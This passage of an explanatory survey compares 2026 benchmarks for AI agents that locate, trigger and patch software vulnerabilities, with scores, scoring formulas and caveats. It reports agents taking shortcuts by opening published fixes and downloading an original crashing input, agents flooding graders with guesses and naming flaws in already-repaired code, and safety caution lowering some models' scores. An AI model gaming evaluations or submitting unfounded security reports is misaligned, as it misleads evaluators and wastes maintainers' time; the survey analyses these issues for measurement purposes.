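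The agent also has to write a program, which is more complex than a string of bytes. For the browser engines the program is in JavaScript, and for Linux it is a C program that makes requests to the kernel. A language model then uses runs on the vulnerable, fixed and latest versions to decide whether the resulting failure comes from the target flaw.

An ordinary user can trigger 98 of the 137 Linux kernel flaws, and for these the agent's program must work without administrator rights. Lee and colleagues had first run everything as administrator, and GPT-5.5 had succeeded on 73 of the 98. When they repeated those 73 successes with an ordinary user's rights, 49 no longer worked. GPT-5.5 then made new attempts with the stricter rule in place from the start and solved 78 of the 98.

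### Results on browsers and Linux

GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, solved 201 of the 344 tasks. The last two columns average over all tasks, solved or not.

| Model and scaffold | V8 | SpiderMonkey | Linux | All tasks | Tokens per task | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 47.6% | 44.2% | 77.4% | 58.4% | 13.9 million | 219 |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 35.0% | 25.0% | 52.6% | 39.0% | 17.2 million | 281 |
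| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 22.3% | 27.9% | 39.4% | 30.8% | 31.7 million | 565 |
| GLM-5, OpenCode | 1.9% | 5.8% | 3.6% | 3.8% | 8.1 million | 119 |
| Kimi K2.5, OpenCode | 1.9% | 2.9% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 7.8 million | 96 |
| MiniMax M2.5, OpenCode | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.6% | 5.9 million | 89 |

The three open-weight models at the bottom scored in single digits on every target. They also did much less work per task and rarely ran out of time, usually stopping early without producing a crash. Newer open-weight models, such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, may do better.

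The table doesn't fairly compare OpenAI's models with Anthropic's. Lee and colleagues used Opus 4.6 because, on the service they used, safeguards blocked the newer Claude models from doing this work. Opus 4.6 also hit the 90-minute limit on 208 of the 344 tasks.

Lee and colleagues attribute the higher Linux scores to how an input reaches the flaw. Programs use the kernel through a fixed set of documented requests, so the agent mainly has to work out which ones to make and in what order. A JavaScript engine translates and optimizes a program while it runs. To reach a flaw there, the agent has to write ordinary-looking code that brings the engine into one particular internal state, which the agent can control only indirectly. GPT-5.5 would have scored 77% on a benchmark of only kernel flaws and about 46% on one of only browser flaws.

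Models score lower on SEC-bench Pro than on CyberGym. Opus 4.6 drops from 66.6% to 30.8%, and GPT-5.5 from 81.8% to 58.4%. These drops would fit with CyberGym's descriptions and harnesses making its tasks easier, but they don't prove it, because SEC-bench Pro also uses larger software, the scaffolds may differ, and many of Opus 4.6's attempts ran out of time.

Internet access also let agents avoid searching for the flaw themselves. In earlier Linux runs, where Codex could go online, GPT-5.5 solved 122 of the 137 tasks. In the logs, agents opened the published fix for the flaw they were supposed to find, and in one case downloaded the original triggering program. Lee and colleagues repeated the Linux runs with Codex offline, which produced the 77.4% in the table. The grading rules had also changed, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of internet access. They describe this precaution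 only for Linux, so lookups may still have raised some of the browser scores.

As with CyberGym, the test runs exposed new flaws. Agents found two zero-days in V8 and a SpiderMonkey flaw that someone else had already reported. One of the V8 flaws bypassed a barrier meant to contain memory errors, and Google paid a $20,000 reward for it.

### Scores for newer models

OpenAI uses SEC-bench Pro to evaluate its own models. It reported 63.1% for GPT-5.5 and 69.8% for GPT-5.5-Cyber in June 2026, then 79.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.4% for GPT-6 Astra in September. GPT-6 Astra's score leaves about 50 of the 344 tasks unsolved, so this benchmark may also soon be too easy for the strongest models.

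OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.5 is almost five points above the 58.4% that Lee and colleagues measured for the same model. This difference, about 16 tasks, shows how much the test setup can affect a score. It is nearly as large as the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, although OpenAI presumably tested those two in the same way. OpenAI's September announcement gives each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort.

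All 344 flaws and their fixes are public, so newer models may have seen some of them in training. OpenAI raises this concern about historical vulnerabilities in general. In response, it tested GPT-6 Astra on newer material, including a set of recent V8 flaws, but that test measures whether a model can build an exploit for a flaw it has been given.

### What the agent still doesn't have to find

OpenAI's description of SEC-bench Pro as a test of "long-horizon vulnerability discovery" is only partly right, because the agent starts with information that nobody has before a real discovery.

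An agent in SEC-bench Pro knows that a flaw exists, so it never loses by continuing until its time runs out. An auditor reading unfamiliar code has to decide when to give up, and often the correct conclusion is that the code is sound. The agent also knows what kind of flaw to look for, so it can ignore everything else that looks suspicious, and it can use the expected error to judge whether it has probably succeeded.

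Giving the agent a list of files to examine removes even more of the work, because it spares the agent much of the search through millions of lines of code. The agent still has to work out what is wrong in those files and how to reach it from outside, which may require reading many other files. This is hard in a browser engine, as the scores of older models show.

Neither benchmark penalizes wrong answers. On V8, Opus 4.6 submitted 927 inputs and GPT-5.5 submitted 100, and one correct input was enough to solve a task. Wrong inputs do little harm when a computer can run and reject each one, but false reports take up a maintainer's time.

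## Finding the vulnerable code in a full repository

CyberGym and SEC-bench Pro only require an agent to make the program fail, so it can pass without saying where the flaw is. Two other benchmarks from 2026, VulnGym and VLoc Bench, score whether the agent locates the flaw. In VulnGym, which Ji and colleagues built at Tencent and several universities, the agent has to identify the path an outsider could take to reach a vulnerability. VLoc Bench, by Priyanshu and colleagues at Cisco, only requires the agent to name the right files, but gives it much less help.

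### How VulnGym scores a path through the code

Ji and colleagues started with 3,632 GitHub advisories about high-risk vulnerabilities. They kept only those from November 2025 to April 2026, so that models were less likely to have seen the answers in training. The project also had to have more than 10,000 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. This left 184 advisories in 23 repositories, including the one for the Open WebUI flaw.

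The benchmark has 408 records, one for each way a flaw can be reached, so some flaws have several. Each record gives the file and line of the entry point (where outside data comes in), the critical operation (an unsafe step or a missing security check) and every step of the trace between them. Two reviewers checked every record against the source code, and a third settled disagreements. The reviewers agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect.

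In the main task, the agent receives the vulnerable repository and the advisory's title and description. It then returns one or more paths. A recorded path counts as found if the agent places both of its ends in the right files and within five lines of the right spots. The two main measures are

entry recall = recorded paths found ÷ all recorded paths

advisory recall = advisories with at least one path found ÷ all advisories

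If an advisory has three paths and the agent finds one, the advisory counts in full toward advisory recall, but only one of the three paths counts toward entry recall. A third measure, edit similarity, compares the agent's trace with the recorded one. It counts the step additions, removals and replacements needed to turn one trace into the other, divides by the length of the longer trace, and subtracts the result from 1. An agent with three wrong steps in a nine-step trace would score 1 − 3/9, or about 0.67.

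The advisory text gives the agent a lot of information about the flaw. For example, the title of the Open WebUI advisory includes the type of flaw, the feature (saved prompts) and the display setting that has to be on. An agent that has read it can go straight to the code for prompts, much as GPT-4.1 searched for the names in CyberGym's descriptions. VulnGym's main task therefore tests whether an agent can explain a reported flaw in terms of the code, which is easier than discovering one. Like CyberGym and SEC-bench Pro, VulnGym doesn't penalize wrong answers.

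### Results on the longest paths

Ji and colleagues classed cases with traces of nine or more steps as hard, which gave 31 advisories with 46 paths. They ran DeepSeek V4 Flash, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M3 on these, each in three scaffolds. They tested no model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the results leave out the strongest closed models.

The best combination, DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenHands, found 7 of the 31 advisories (22.58%). It found 7 of the 46 paths, so it found exactly one path for each of those advisories. The other eight combinations found between two and five advisories, and DeepSeek V4 Flash found only three in Claude Code.

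Thirty-one cases are too few to rank nine agents. The best agent succeeded on 7 of them (23%), and the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 11% to 40%.

In most of the 347 failures, the agent got both ends of the path wrong, the entry point and the critical operation. In 27% of failures it chose the wrong file for both, and in 30% it chose at least one right file but no right line. In another 23% it found the critical operation but missed the entry point, while the reverse happened in only 9%. The rest contained no usable answer.

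### Giving the agent part of the answer

Three easier tasks help to show where agents go wrong. In two of them the agent receives one end of the path and has to find the other. File recall is the share of recorded locations for which the agent named the right file, and line recall requires it to come within five lines. Precision is the share of the agent's answers that match a recorded location. Each figure is the best that any of the nine agents achieved on the hard cases:

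| The agent receives | It must find | File recall | Line recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The critical operation | The entry points | 30.2% | 18.6% | 11.1% |
| The entry point | The critical operations | 51.2% | 30.2% | 5.2% |

Agents found entry points harder to locate than unsafe operations, probably because an unsafe operation often looks suspicious by itself, whereas an entry point may be an ordinary request handler. To connect the entry point to the flaw, the agent must trace backward through the code that calls the unsafe operation. Precision was poor in both tasks, reaching 11.1% at best, which means about eight of every nine answers were wrong.

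In the third task, the agent receives both ends of the trace and has to fill in the steps between them. The nine agents recovered between 31% and 54% of the recorded steps, but at least 73% of the steps they listed weren't in the record. Some of these mismatches may be harmless, since two people describing the same path could choose different lines. Still, the best edit similarity was only 36%, so locating the two ends is only part of the difficulty.

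*FaultLoc*, a benchmark of 900 real vulnerabilities, gives the agent a bug report and an input that triggers the flaw. The agent has to identify the code responsible, which can be far from where the program crashes. Even frontier agents achieved only 40% overlap with the faulty lines and often chose the wrong file.

### Searching with only a weakness class

VLoc Bench gives the model no bug report, advisory text or triggering input. Its 500 tasks come from 290 repositories and cover 147 weakness classes. Go projects make up 43% of the tasks, Java 21% and JavaScript 18%, and most of the rest are in Python or Rust. This range makes it a useful complement to CyberGym and other benchmarks that focus on memory errors in C and C++.

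The agent receives MITRE's general description of one weakness class and the repository as it was just before a security fix. For a flaw like the one in Open WebUI, the agent would learn little more from the description than that the software puts text from users into a web page without making it safe. That could apply to any page in the project. The agent has only 15 commands for listing, searching and reading files, and it can't run the software to test a suspicion.

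One of the easier tasks uses a 134-kilobyte JavaScript library from Yahoo and the vulnerability class for cross-site scripting. GPT-5.5 listed the files, read the main one in sections, searched for the code that makes special characters safe, and named the correct file. It used all 15 commands. The median repository in the benchmark is about 30 times larger.

As in SEC-bench Pro, though, the agent knows which kind of flaw to look for.

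### Scoring a list of files

The correct answer for each task is the set of program files that the developers changed in the fix, excluding tests and documentation. The median task has three such files, and about 15% of tasks have ten or more. Using this set as the answer key lets software grade every task the same way, though it may not be the right key.

Priyanshu and colleagues combine precision and recall into one number, F1:

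precision = correct files named ÷ all files named

recall = correct files named ÷ all correct files

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a fix touched three files, and the agent names four, of which two are right. Its precision is 2/4 = 0.50 and its recall is 2/3 ≈ 0.67, which gives

F1 = 2 × 0.50 × 0.67 ÷ (0.50 + 0.67) ≈ 0.57.

An agent can't raise its F1 much by listing every file that looks relevant. If three files were correct and it named 30, including those three, its recall would be perfect but its precision would be 0.10, so its F1 would be 0.18. If it named one correct file and nothing else, its F1 would be 0.50. An agent that names no files scores zero.

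The benchmark score is the average F1 over all 500 tasks, and each published figure is the mean of three runs. The table below shows some of the 31 systems tested. Its last column comes from a second test, run on the repositories after the fix, where the correct response is to name no files.

| System | F1 | Precision | Recall | Named no files after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 0.229 | 0.310 | 0.221 | 27.9% |
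| Antares-3B | 0.223 | 0.298 | 0.219 | 3.4% |
| GPT-5.5, default effort | 0.221 | 0.305 | 0.211 | 19.2% |
| Antares-1B | 0.209 | 0.268 | 0.221 | 0.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.186 | 0.226 | 0.186 | 58.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.152 | 0.190 | 0.153 | 32.9% |
| Semgrep | 0.086 | 0.091 | 0.155 | 91.2% |
| GPT-5 | 0.048 | 0.062 | 0.048 | 74.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.024 | 0.038 | 0.021 | 86.8% |
| CodeQL | 0.023 | 0.025 | 0.030 | 98.8% |

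GPT-5.5 had the best score, 0.229, though this isn't the share of tasks it solved. It named exactly the right set of files in 10% of its attempts and at least one right file in 36%. In 48% it named only wrong files, and in the remaining 16% it named none, nearly always because it ran out of commands.

None of the 27 models named a correct file in 192 of the 500 tasks (38.4%). Most of these tasks involve large Go and Java repositories. If the models failed independently of one another, far fewer tasks would remain unsolved, so something about the tasks or the test conditions must cause them all to fail.

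A model can also score low because it is reluctant to do the task. GPT-5 scored half as well as the smaller GPT-5 Mini, which reached 0.098. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that safety training is part of the reason, since OpenAI has reported that GPT-5 is more cautious about security work that could help attackers. They left out Anthropic's models because of cost. A full run with Claude Opus 4.8 would have cost more than $600, compared with $141 for GPT-5.5 at its highest effort.

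### Static-analysis tools and small specialized models

Static-analysis tools check source code for known patterns of mistakes without running it. Companies have used them for decades, and they make a natural baseline for language models. Priyanshu and colleagues ran three such tools. Semgrep with its default rules scored highest, at 0.086, which beat 14 of the 27 language models. When they limited Semgrep to rules for the relevant weakness class, its score fell to 0.052. CodeQL scored 0.023 and Horusec 0.020.

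GPT-5.5 scored more than twice as high as the best conventional tool, although its lead in recall was smaller (0.221 against 0.155). The comparison is a little unfair to the tools because they look for many kinds of problems at once, and the benchmark counts a genuine flaw as a wrong answer if it isn't the one in the advisory.

The most surprising scores came from Antares, a family of models that Cisco trained for this task. Antares-3B has 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and can run on an ordinary graphics card. It scored 0.223, about the same as GPT-5.5, while GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, scored 0.186. A full run of the benchmark with Antares-3B costs about 82 cents. Axios' *Cisco open-sources AI models for bug hunting* (2026) reports that in July Cisco released the two smaller versions, which have 350 million and 1 billion parameters.

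In *Antares*, Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues (2026) trained small IBM models that initially scored almost zero on VLoc Bench. They first trained the models on examples of security reasoning and of searching code from a terminal. They then had the models practice on vulnerable repositories and rewarded them for naming the right files. After this training, the models tended to search, check a candidate and refine the search, while an untrained model might just browse.

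The Antares result is good evidence that training on this task can make up for a large difference in model size. It is weaker evidence that a small model matches GPT-5.5 at security work, because largely the same team made the models and the benchmark. Antares was also trained with the same kind of prompt, tools and command limit that the benchmark uses, while GPT-5.5 had to adapt to them. Antares-3B's training did transfer to one other task, locating ordinary software bugs, where it came close to a 4-billion-parameter model trained for it. But the last column of the table shows that Antares-3B still named files in 96.6% of the repositories after the fix, which is a serious weakness.

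The F1 score encourages guessing. On a vulnerable repository, an agent scores zero whether it names no file or only wrong ones, so guessing can only help. Training on such scores would do little to teach a model to name no file when it is unsure.

### Which repositories are hard to search

The models did much worse in larger repositories. Averaged over all the models, F1 was 0.598 in repositories smaller than 100 kilobytes and 0.058 in those larger than 10 megabytes. Only 20 tasks are in the smallest group, but every model's score fell as repository size increased. Nearly half of the tasks, 223, are in the largest group, so the overall scores mostly reflect performance on larger projects.

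Priyanshu and colleagues also used a regression to estimate which of 52 task features predict the score. The strongest predictor was the share of the code contained in the five largest files. When much of the code is in a few big files, an agent can reach the relevant part with a handful of commands, because each command covers more of the code than it would in a project with many small files and deep folders. The severity of the vulnerability and the number of files to be found made almost no difference.

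These features explain only part of the difficulty. The regression accounts for about 16% of the variation in scores on data it wasn't fitted to. The effect of dispersed code may also depend on the limit of 15 commands, since an agent with hundreds of commands could open many small files.

Agents that used more of their commands generally scored higher, with a correlation of 0.72 across the 27 models. This doesn't prove that searching longer helps, because weak models often gave up early or wasted commands on errors. GPT-5.5 rarely stopped early, and its most common failure was finishing the search but naming the wrong files.

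### The same repositories after the fix

The second part of VLoc Bench tests whether an agent can recognize that a flaw is gone. The agent receives each repository in its repaired state, with the same weakness class, instructions and commands. It passes if it names no files as vulnerable. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort passed on 27.9% of the repaired repositories and named files in the other 72.1%.

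GPT-5.5 named files almost as often when the flaw had been repaired as when it was present. It did so in about 84% of its attempts on the vulnerable versions and in 72% or 81% on the repaired versions, depending on its effort setting. Its reports under these conditions are therefore very weak evidence that the flaw exists.

The problem is much worse when flaws are rare. Suppose someone used GPT-5.5 to check 1,000 repositories for one type of flaw, and 10 of them had it. If the model behaved as it did in the benchmark, the 990 sound repositories would produce

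990 × 0.721 ≈ 714

false reports. There could be at most 10 correct ones, even if the model found every flaw. At most 1.4% of the reports would be right. To make half of the reports correct, a model that found all 10 flaws would have to stay silent on about 99% of the sound repositories.

The real number could be higher or lower than 714, because the repaired repositories aren't typical sound code. Each recently had a flaw of the type the agent is looking for, and the code around the fix may still look suspicious. Some may also contain another real vulnerability of the same type, and the benchmark would count a report of it as false. The agents also couldn't run the software, whereas an agent that can build a proof of concept could discard many of its mistakes before reporting them.

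Reporting no flaw isn't always a sign of good judgment. GPT-5 Nano passed 86.8% of the time, but it rarely found anything in the vulnerable repositories. An untrained IBM model passed every time, with an F1 of zero. The benchmark also counts an agent that runs out of commands as having passed. GLM-5.2 had one of the better combinations, with an F1 of 0.186 and a pass rate of 58.2%, but it ran out of commands in 29% of the vulnerable repositories, which suggests that some of its passes also came from running out of commands.

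Newer models can have trouble recognizing a fix even in a single function. *MetaVul* (Ceka, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 430 before-and-after pairs of functions from PrimeVul. A model got credit for a pair only if it judged both functions correctly. An improved scaffold raised Claude Opus 5's score by 14.7 percentage points, or 1.7-fold, which implies that it still failed on more than half of the pairs. The model saw only the functions, not the rest of the program.

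### Results from newer models

The best scores on VulnGym (22.58%) and VLoc Bench (0.229) probably understate what current AI can do, because the newest OpenAI model in either set of results is GPT-5.5, from April 2026. On SEC-bench Pro, GPT-6 Astra scored more than 20 percentage points higher than GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's own tests. Other studies have tested newer models on related searches, but none repeats VLoc Bench's task.

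*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) tests agents on 265 real code changes that introduced a vulnerability into projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. The agent receives the change, the developer's message and the full repository, but no weakness class or description of the flaw. It gets credit only if it explains the cause. Grok 4.6 succeeded on 78.1% of the changes, GPT-6 Sol on 76.2%, GLM 5.3 on 74.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 on 74.0%. The differences among the four were not statistically significant.

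The older GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 55.8%. With the same scaffold and effort setting, GPT-6 Sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol missed, while GPT-5.6 Sol found just four that GPT-6 Sol missed. Such a large improvement between successive models is a good reason not to treat GPT-5.5's score on VLoc Bench as current.

These scores are much higher than those on VLoc Bench, partly because agents have much less code to search. No change covers more than 30 files or 2,000 lines, and the flawed file is almost always among them. In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. In one nine-line change to the download tool curl, all eight models reported a problem in the right file, but most misdiagnosed it. They would have earned full credit for that file on VLoc Bench. VLoc Bench scores may therefore overstate how well agents understand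 the flaws, while the benchmark's command limit makes agents look worse at searching.

Yang and colleagues found that the models' average success rate fell from about 70% when a flaw's cause was in one file to under 40% when it involved five or more. In VLoc Bench, the number of files barely mattered, perhaps because an agent can earn partial credit for one file without understanding how the others contribute to the flaw.

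*PROBE* (2026) is closer to a search of a whole repository, but it covers bugs of every kind, not just security flaws. Claude Opus 5 audited five Python and JavaScript projects with 755 known bugs. It found 21.2% of them, and 10.0% of its 1,707 reports matched a known bug. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well, while Claude Sonnet 5 found less than half as many. The 10.0% is a lower limit on the share of correct reports, since some unmatched reports may describe real bugs that nobody had recorded. As in VLoc Bench, results varied widely by repository, with average recall ranging from about 3% in one project to more than 40% in two others. The number of known bugs didn't explain the difference.

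*SoK* (2026), a survey from November, is much more favorable, rating agents as able to find and confirm vulnerabilities as correctly as an expert and without human help, even when they run on open-weight models. This is compatible with low benchmark scores, because the survey rates what agents have been shown to do, while VLoc Bench measures how often they succeed under tight limits.

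## Audits in which the agent is not told which flaw to look for

VLoc Bench tells the agent which kind of flaw to look for, and CyberGym's main task describes the flaw itself. Someone auditing unfamiliar code has neither kind of help. Evaluators can test an agent without this help and still grade its results if they have their own list of flaws in the code. To get this list, they either plant the flaws themselves or use an old version of a program whose flaws were discovered later.

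### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the largest competition of this kind, the two-year AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025. Each had built an automated system from language models and conventional tools such as fuzzers. The systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. The organizers had planted 63 flaws in real C and Java projects, including curl and Wireshark. Most were new flaws inspired by old ones, so the models could not have seen them in training.

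In the final, the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. DARPA first said the final had 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number to 63, so some older accounts give 77% and 61%.

These percentages combine the work of all seven teams. NYU Tandon's *Alum-run cybersecurity company Trail of Bits wins big* reports that the runner-up, Trail of Bits, found 28 flaws and patched 19. Twenty-eight is less than half of the planted total.

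The final also required less searching than the 54 million lines of code suggest. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the official competition database, reports that 30 of the 63 flaws were in code changes that the organizers gave to the systems, none longer than 1,407 lines. The other 33 could be anywhere in a repository.

Finding many of the flaws didn't require a language model either. When Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing on the same projects under ideal conditions, it found 34 of the 63 flaws. These included 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs often have to follow complicated formats. The teams' systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing missed, and Zhang and colleagues credit most of this advantage to language models. However, 15 of those 22 were in the supplied code changes, so the models helped most clearly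 with identifying the flaw in a small piece of code and working out how to trigger it.

The ranking of the teams is a poor measure of how good their methods were, because most of the difference in scores came from systems breaking down. Two teams that were doing well stopped scoring partway through, probably because Wireshark needed about a terabyte of disk space once compiled. False reports affected scores less. A team whose submissions on a challenge were half wrong lost only about 6% of its points there.

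The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 in August 2025, with patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects, with patches for 12. Every team found at least one. After the final, DARPA paid the teams to examine important open-source software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects by March 2026.

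DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. In DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a "task" is one successful submission, such as a proof of concept or a patch, so a flaw that several teams found and fixed counts many times. The $152 probably covers only language models, which accounted for $82,000 of the $359,000 total spending. If it covered all spending, there would have been about 2,360 successful submissions, more than seven teams could plausibly have made on 63 flaws. Total spending comes to about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws in DARPA's count, 54 planted and 18 real.

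### Finding and repairing planted flaws

CWE-bench, published in November 2026, tests single agents running much newer models. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues at Collinear AI planted new flaws in real open-source projects to make 250 tasks, each targeting one entry in MITRE's CWE catalogue. Together, the tasks span eight programming languages and cover 185 entries, which the researchers group into ten broader classes. The researchers tell the agent what the software does and what threats it faces, but not what the flaw is, where it is, or how many places contain it.

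It has an hour to repair the code. An attempt passes if the researchers' exploits no longer work and the software still does its job. Eleven agents made four attempts at each task. Seven of them are shown here:

| Model | Passes per attempt | Passes at least once in four | Gain from retries (points) | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | 12.1 | $1.85 |
| Muse Wonder | 66.1% | 78.8% | 12.7 | $2.73 |
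| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.0% | 77.2% | 12.2 | $3.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | 8.6 | $3.87 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | 16.0 | $0.04 |
| Grok 4.7 | 54.7% | 71.2% | 16.5 | $2.97 |
| GLM 5.3 | 42.0% | 63.6% | 21.6 | $0.58 |

Retries helped less than one might expect. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, an agent that passes 67.1% of the time would pass at least once in four attempts on

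1 − 0.329⁴ ≈ 0.99,

or 99% of the tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 managed 79.2%, so its failures were concentrated in tasks that it failed again and again. GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent model. It passed all four attempts on 138 tasks and had mixed results on only 44, which left little for retries to add.

The gain from retries is also hard to use in practice. The researchers could tell which of the four attempts had worked because they had written exploits to test them, but someone with four different patches for an unknown flaw has no such exploit.

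Combining agents helped about as much as retries. The three leading agents together solved 226 of the 250 tasks at least once, compared with 198 for Claude Opus 5.5 alone. All eleven together left 20 unsolved. The best agent depended on the type of flaw. Failures of authentication and failures of trust between parts of a system were the hardest, with best scores of 59.8% and 58.3%. GPT-6 Astra reached 79.5% on flaws in cryptography and the handling of secrets.

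DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost by far the least. Its cost per attempt divided by its success rate is about 7 cents per successful repair, compared with $2.76 for Claude Opus 5.5. At that price, a company could audit its code after every change, although someone would still have to determine which repairs were good.

These scores are much higher than those on VLoc Bench, but the models on CWE-bench are newer, have an hour and can run the software. CWE-bench also has no direct penalty for false alarms. Every task contains a flaw, and an agent can rewrite any amount of sound code if the software keeps working. A 67% pass rate is good evidence that agents can find and repair many planted flaws, but it doesn't show how many false reports they would make on code without any.

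### The stage at which attempts fail

A failed attempt on CWE-bench may mean that the agent overlooked the flaw or repaired it badly. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) scores the stages in order. Its 920 flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, as CyberGym's do, and affect 139 C and C++ projects. The median project has 1,811 files.

The agent gets the code and the tools to build it, but no description of a flaw. It must produce an input that crashes the program, then write a patch that prevents the crash without breaking the project's own tests. A final check shows whether the patch also stops the crash that OSS-Fuzz originally recorded, which would mean the agent had fixed the flaw on the evaluators' list. Each attempt was limited to $10 and 90 minutes, except in the last row.

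| Model | Causes a crash | Stops that crash | Tests still pass | Listed flaw fixed | Success when given the crashing input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.9% | 66.2% | 65.9% | 22.2% | 87.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.4% | 44.3% | 43.8% | 20.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.7% | 39.5% | 37.9% | 15.7% | 84.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 66.3% | 65.0% | 62.6% | 26.2% | 85.8% |

Most failures happened at the first stage. GPT-5.4 failed to cause a crash in 32.1% of its attempts and failed later in another 2.0%. So 97% of the attempts that caused a crash ended with a patch that passed the tests, though some passing patches are still wrong. The older Claude Opus 4.5, tested on the first 615 tasks, repaired 82.3% of flaws when it had the crashing input and 19.2% when it started from nothing.

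Shi, Rheem and colleagues conclude that discovery is the main bottleneck. Berkeley RDI, the UC Berkeley research center behind the benchmark, says the same in its *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) and adds that the newest models are closing the gap quickly. The results don't fully establish that discovery is the main bottleneck, because the first stage requires both finding a flaw and building an input that triggers it. GPT-4.1 failed 83% of CyberGym tasks even when it could see the developers' fix, so an agent may well recognize a flaw and still fail to cause a crash.

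Shi, Rheem and colleagues write that a typical successful attempt began with the agent taking keywords from a description of the vulnerability. They do not explain how this fits with the end-to-end test, which is supposed to withhold any such description.

GPT-5.4 completed the first three steps in 65.9% of its attempts, but passed the last check, whether it had fixed the listed flaw, in only 22.2%. In about two-thirds of its successes it had fixed something else, so an evaluator who accepted only the listed flaws would have given it about a third of the score.

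Accepting every crash has the opposite problem, because nobody checked whether an attacker could use these other flaws, and an old version of a program may contain many memory errors that are easy to trigger and do little harm. The 65.9% therefore measures how often GPT-5.4 can find and fix at least one memory error in a project, which is easier than finding a particular one or a dangerous one.

### Replacing the list with branches of a program

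Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real program, so a score based on a list can't show what share of them an agent finds. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *SWE-Test* by asking the agent to reach a given branch, one of two paths a program can take depending on some condition, instead of asking it to find flaws. They ran a fuzzer on 16 real C and C++ programs and recorded inputs that reached branches no earlier input had reached. The agent receives the source code and one of these branches, and has to write an input that makes the program take it. The fuzzer's input proves that such an input exists.

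The researchers ran 60 tasks both with and without a way for the agent to check how close its input came to the branch. Qwen3.8-Max did best in both settings, scoring 55.0% with this feedback and 50.0% without any. All the models came from four Chinese developers, so the results don't cover models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

Across seven models using Claude Code, the average success rate was 36.4% with feedback and 19.3% without. The average can be divided into two steps:

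with feedback: 0.752 × 0.484 ≈ 0.364

without feedback: 0.626 × 0.308 ≈ 0.193

The first number in each line is the share of attempts that reached the function containing the branch, and the second is the share of those that took the branch. With feedback, agents usually reached the right function, but more than half the time they couldn't satisfy the branch's condition once there. This supports the doubt about CyberGym-E2E, because if building a precise input is so hard when the agent knows the exact branch, that difficulty probably explains many of the failures that look like failures to discover a flaw.

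The pattern varied between programs. In those that read SQL, the database query language, 82% of attempts never reached the right function.

Reaching a branch is a poor substitute for finding a flaw in one respect, because the agent doesn't have to notice that anything is wrong. Shi, Lin and colleagues call their measure a proxy. They also ran an open-ended version, in which five models had 12 hours with each of 11 programs. A fuzzer had already run on each program for 72 hours and reached the easy branches. The agents scored points for reaching new code, and the researchers confirmed by hand any bugs the agents found. The agents found 13 distinct bugs in six programs, and Qwen3.8-Max-Preview found seven of them.

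The models that reached more code generally found more bugs. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached the most new code in the Python interpreter and found no bugs there, while Qwen3.8-Max-Preview reached less and found two. An agent can run a flawed line without causing the failure, or without recognizing it.

### Reviewing changes before developers accept them

In the October study of code review by Yang and colleagues, a model has to explain the flaw that a change introduced, but doesn't have to produce a crash or a patch. The best four models succeeded about three-quarters of the time, but their averages include many flaws that nearly every model found. On flaws that few of the other models found, the best four succeeded about half the time and the remaining four at most a fifth. There were 23 flaws that none of the eight models found.

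Developers who read only the first item in each report would catch fewer flaws than those who read the whole report. Grok 4.6, which had the highest overall score, put the correct explanation first for only 46% to 56% of the changes. Average success was about half on logic errors and nearly three-quarters on memory errors.

Software designed for security review didn't reliably help. With OpenAI's Codex Security, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 55.8% to 47.5%, mostly because the model more often reported nothing, and the average cost was about five times as high. Anthropic's Defending Code raised Claude Opus 5.5's rate by 7.7 points, at about ten times the median cost. This combination was the only setup to find all ten flaws that depended on the timing of simultaneous operations. Prompts and budgets also differed, so these results apply to each product as a whole.

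Yang and colleagues also gave the agents a repaired version of each change. No agent was judged to have reported the original flaw as still present in these versions. But more than nine in ten of the reports that contained any finding still named a file that had held the flaw. The test counted only claims about the original flaw, so it doesn't measure how many of the other findings were false.

### Benchmarks from companies that sell scanning

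Two companies that make money from AI security scans have built tests that count false reports. One of them, the startup depthfirst, sells security agents and includes its own model in its comparison. Its *Introducing dfbench v1* (2026) describes a private set of 253 tasks containing 910 historical flaws. The median repository has 2,169 files, and 15% of the flaws can be understood only by reading more than one repository.

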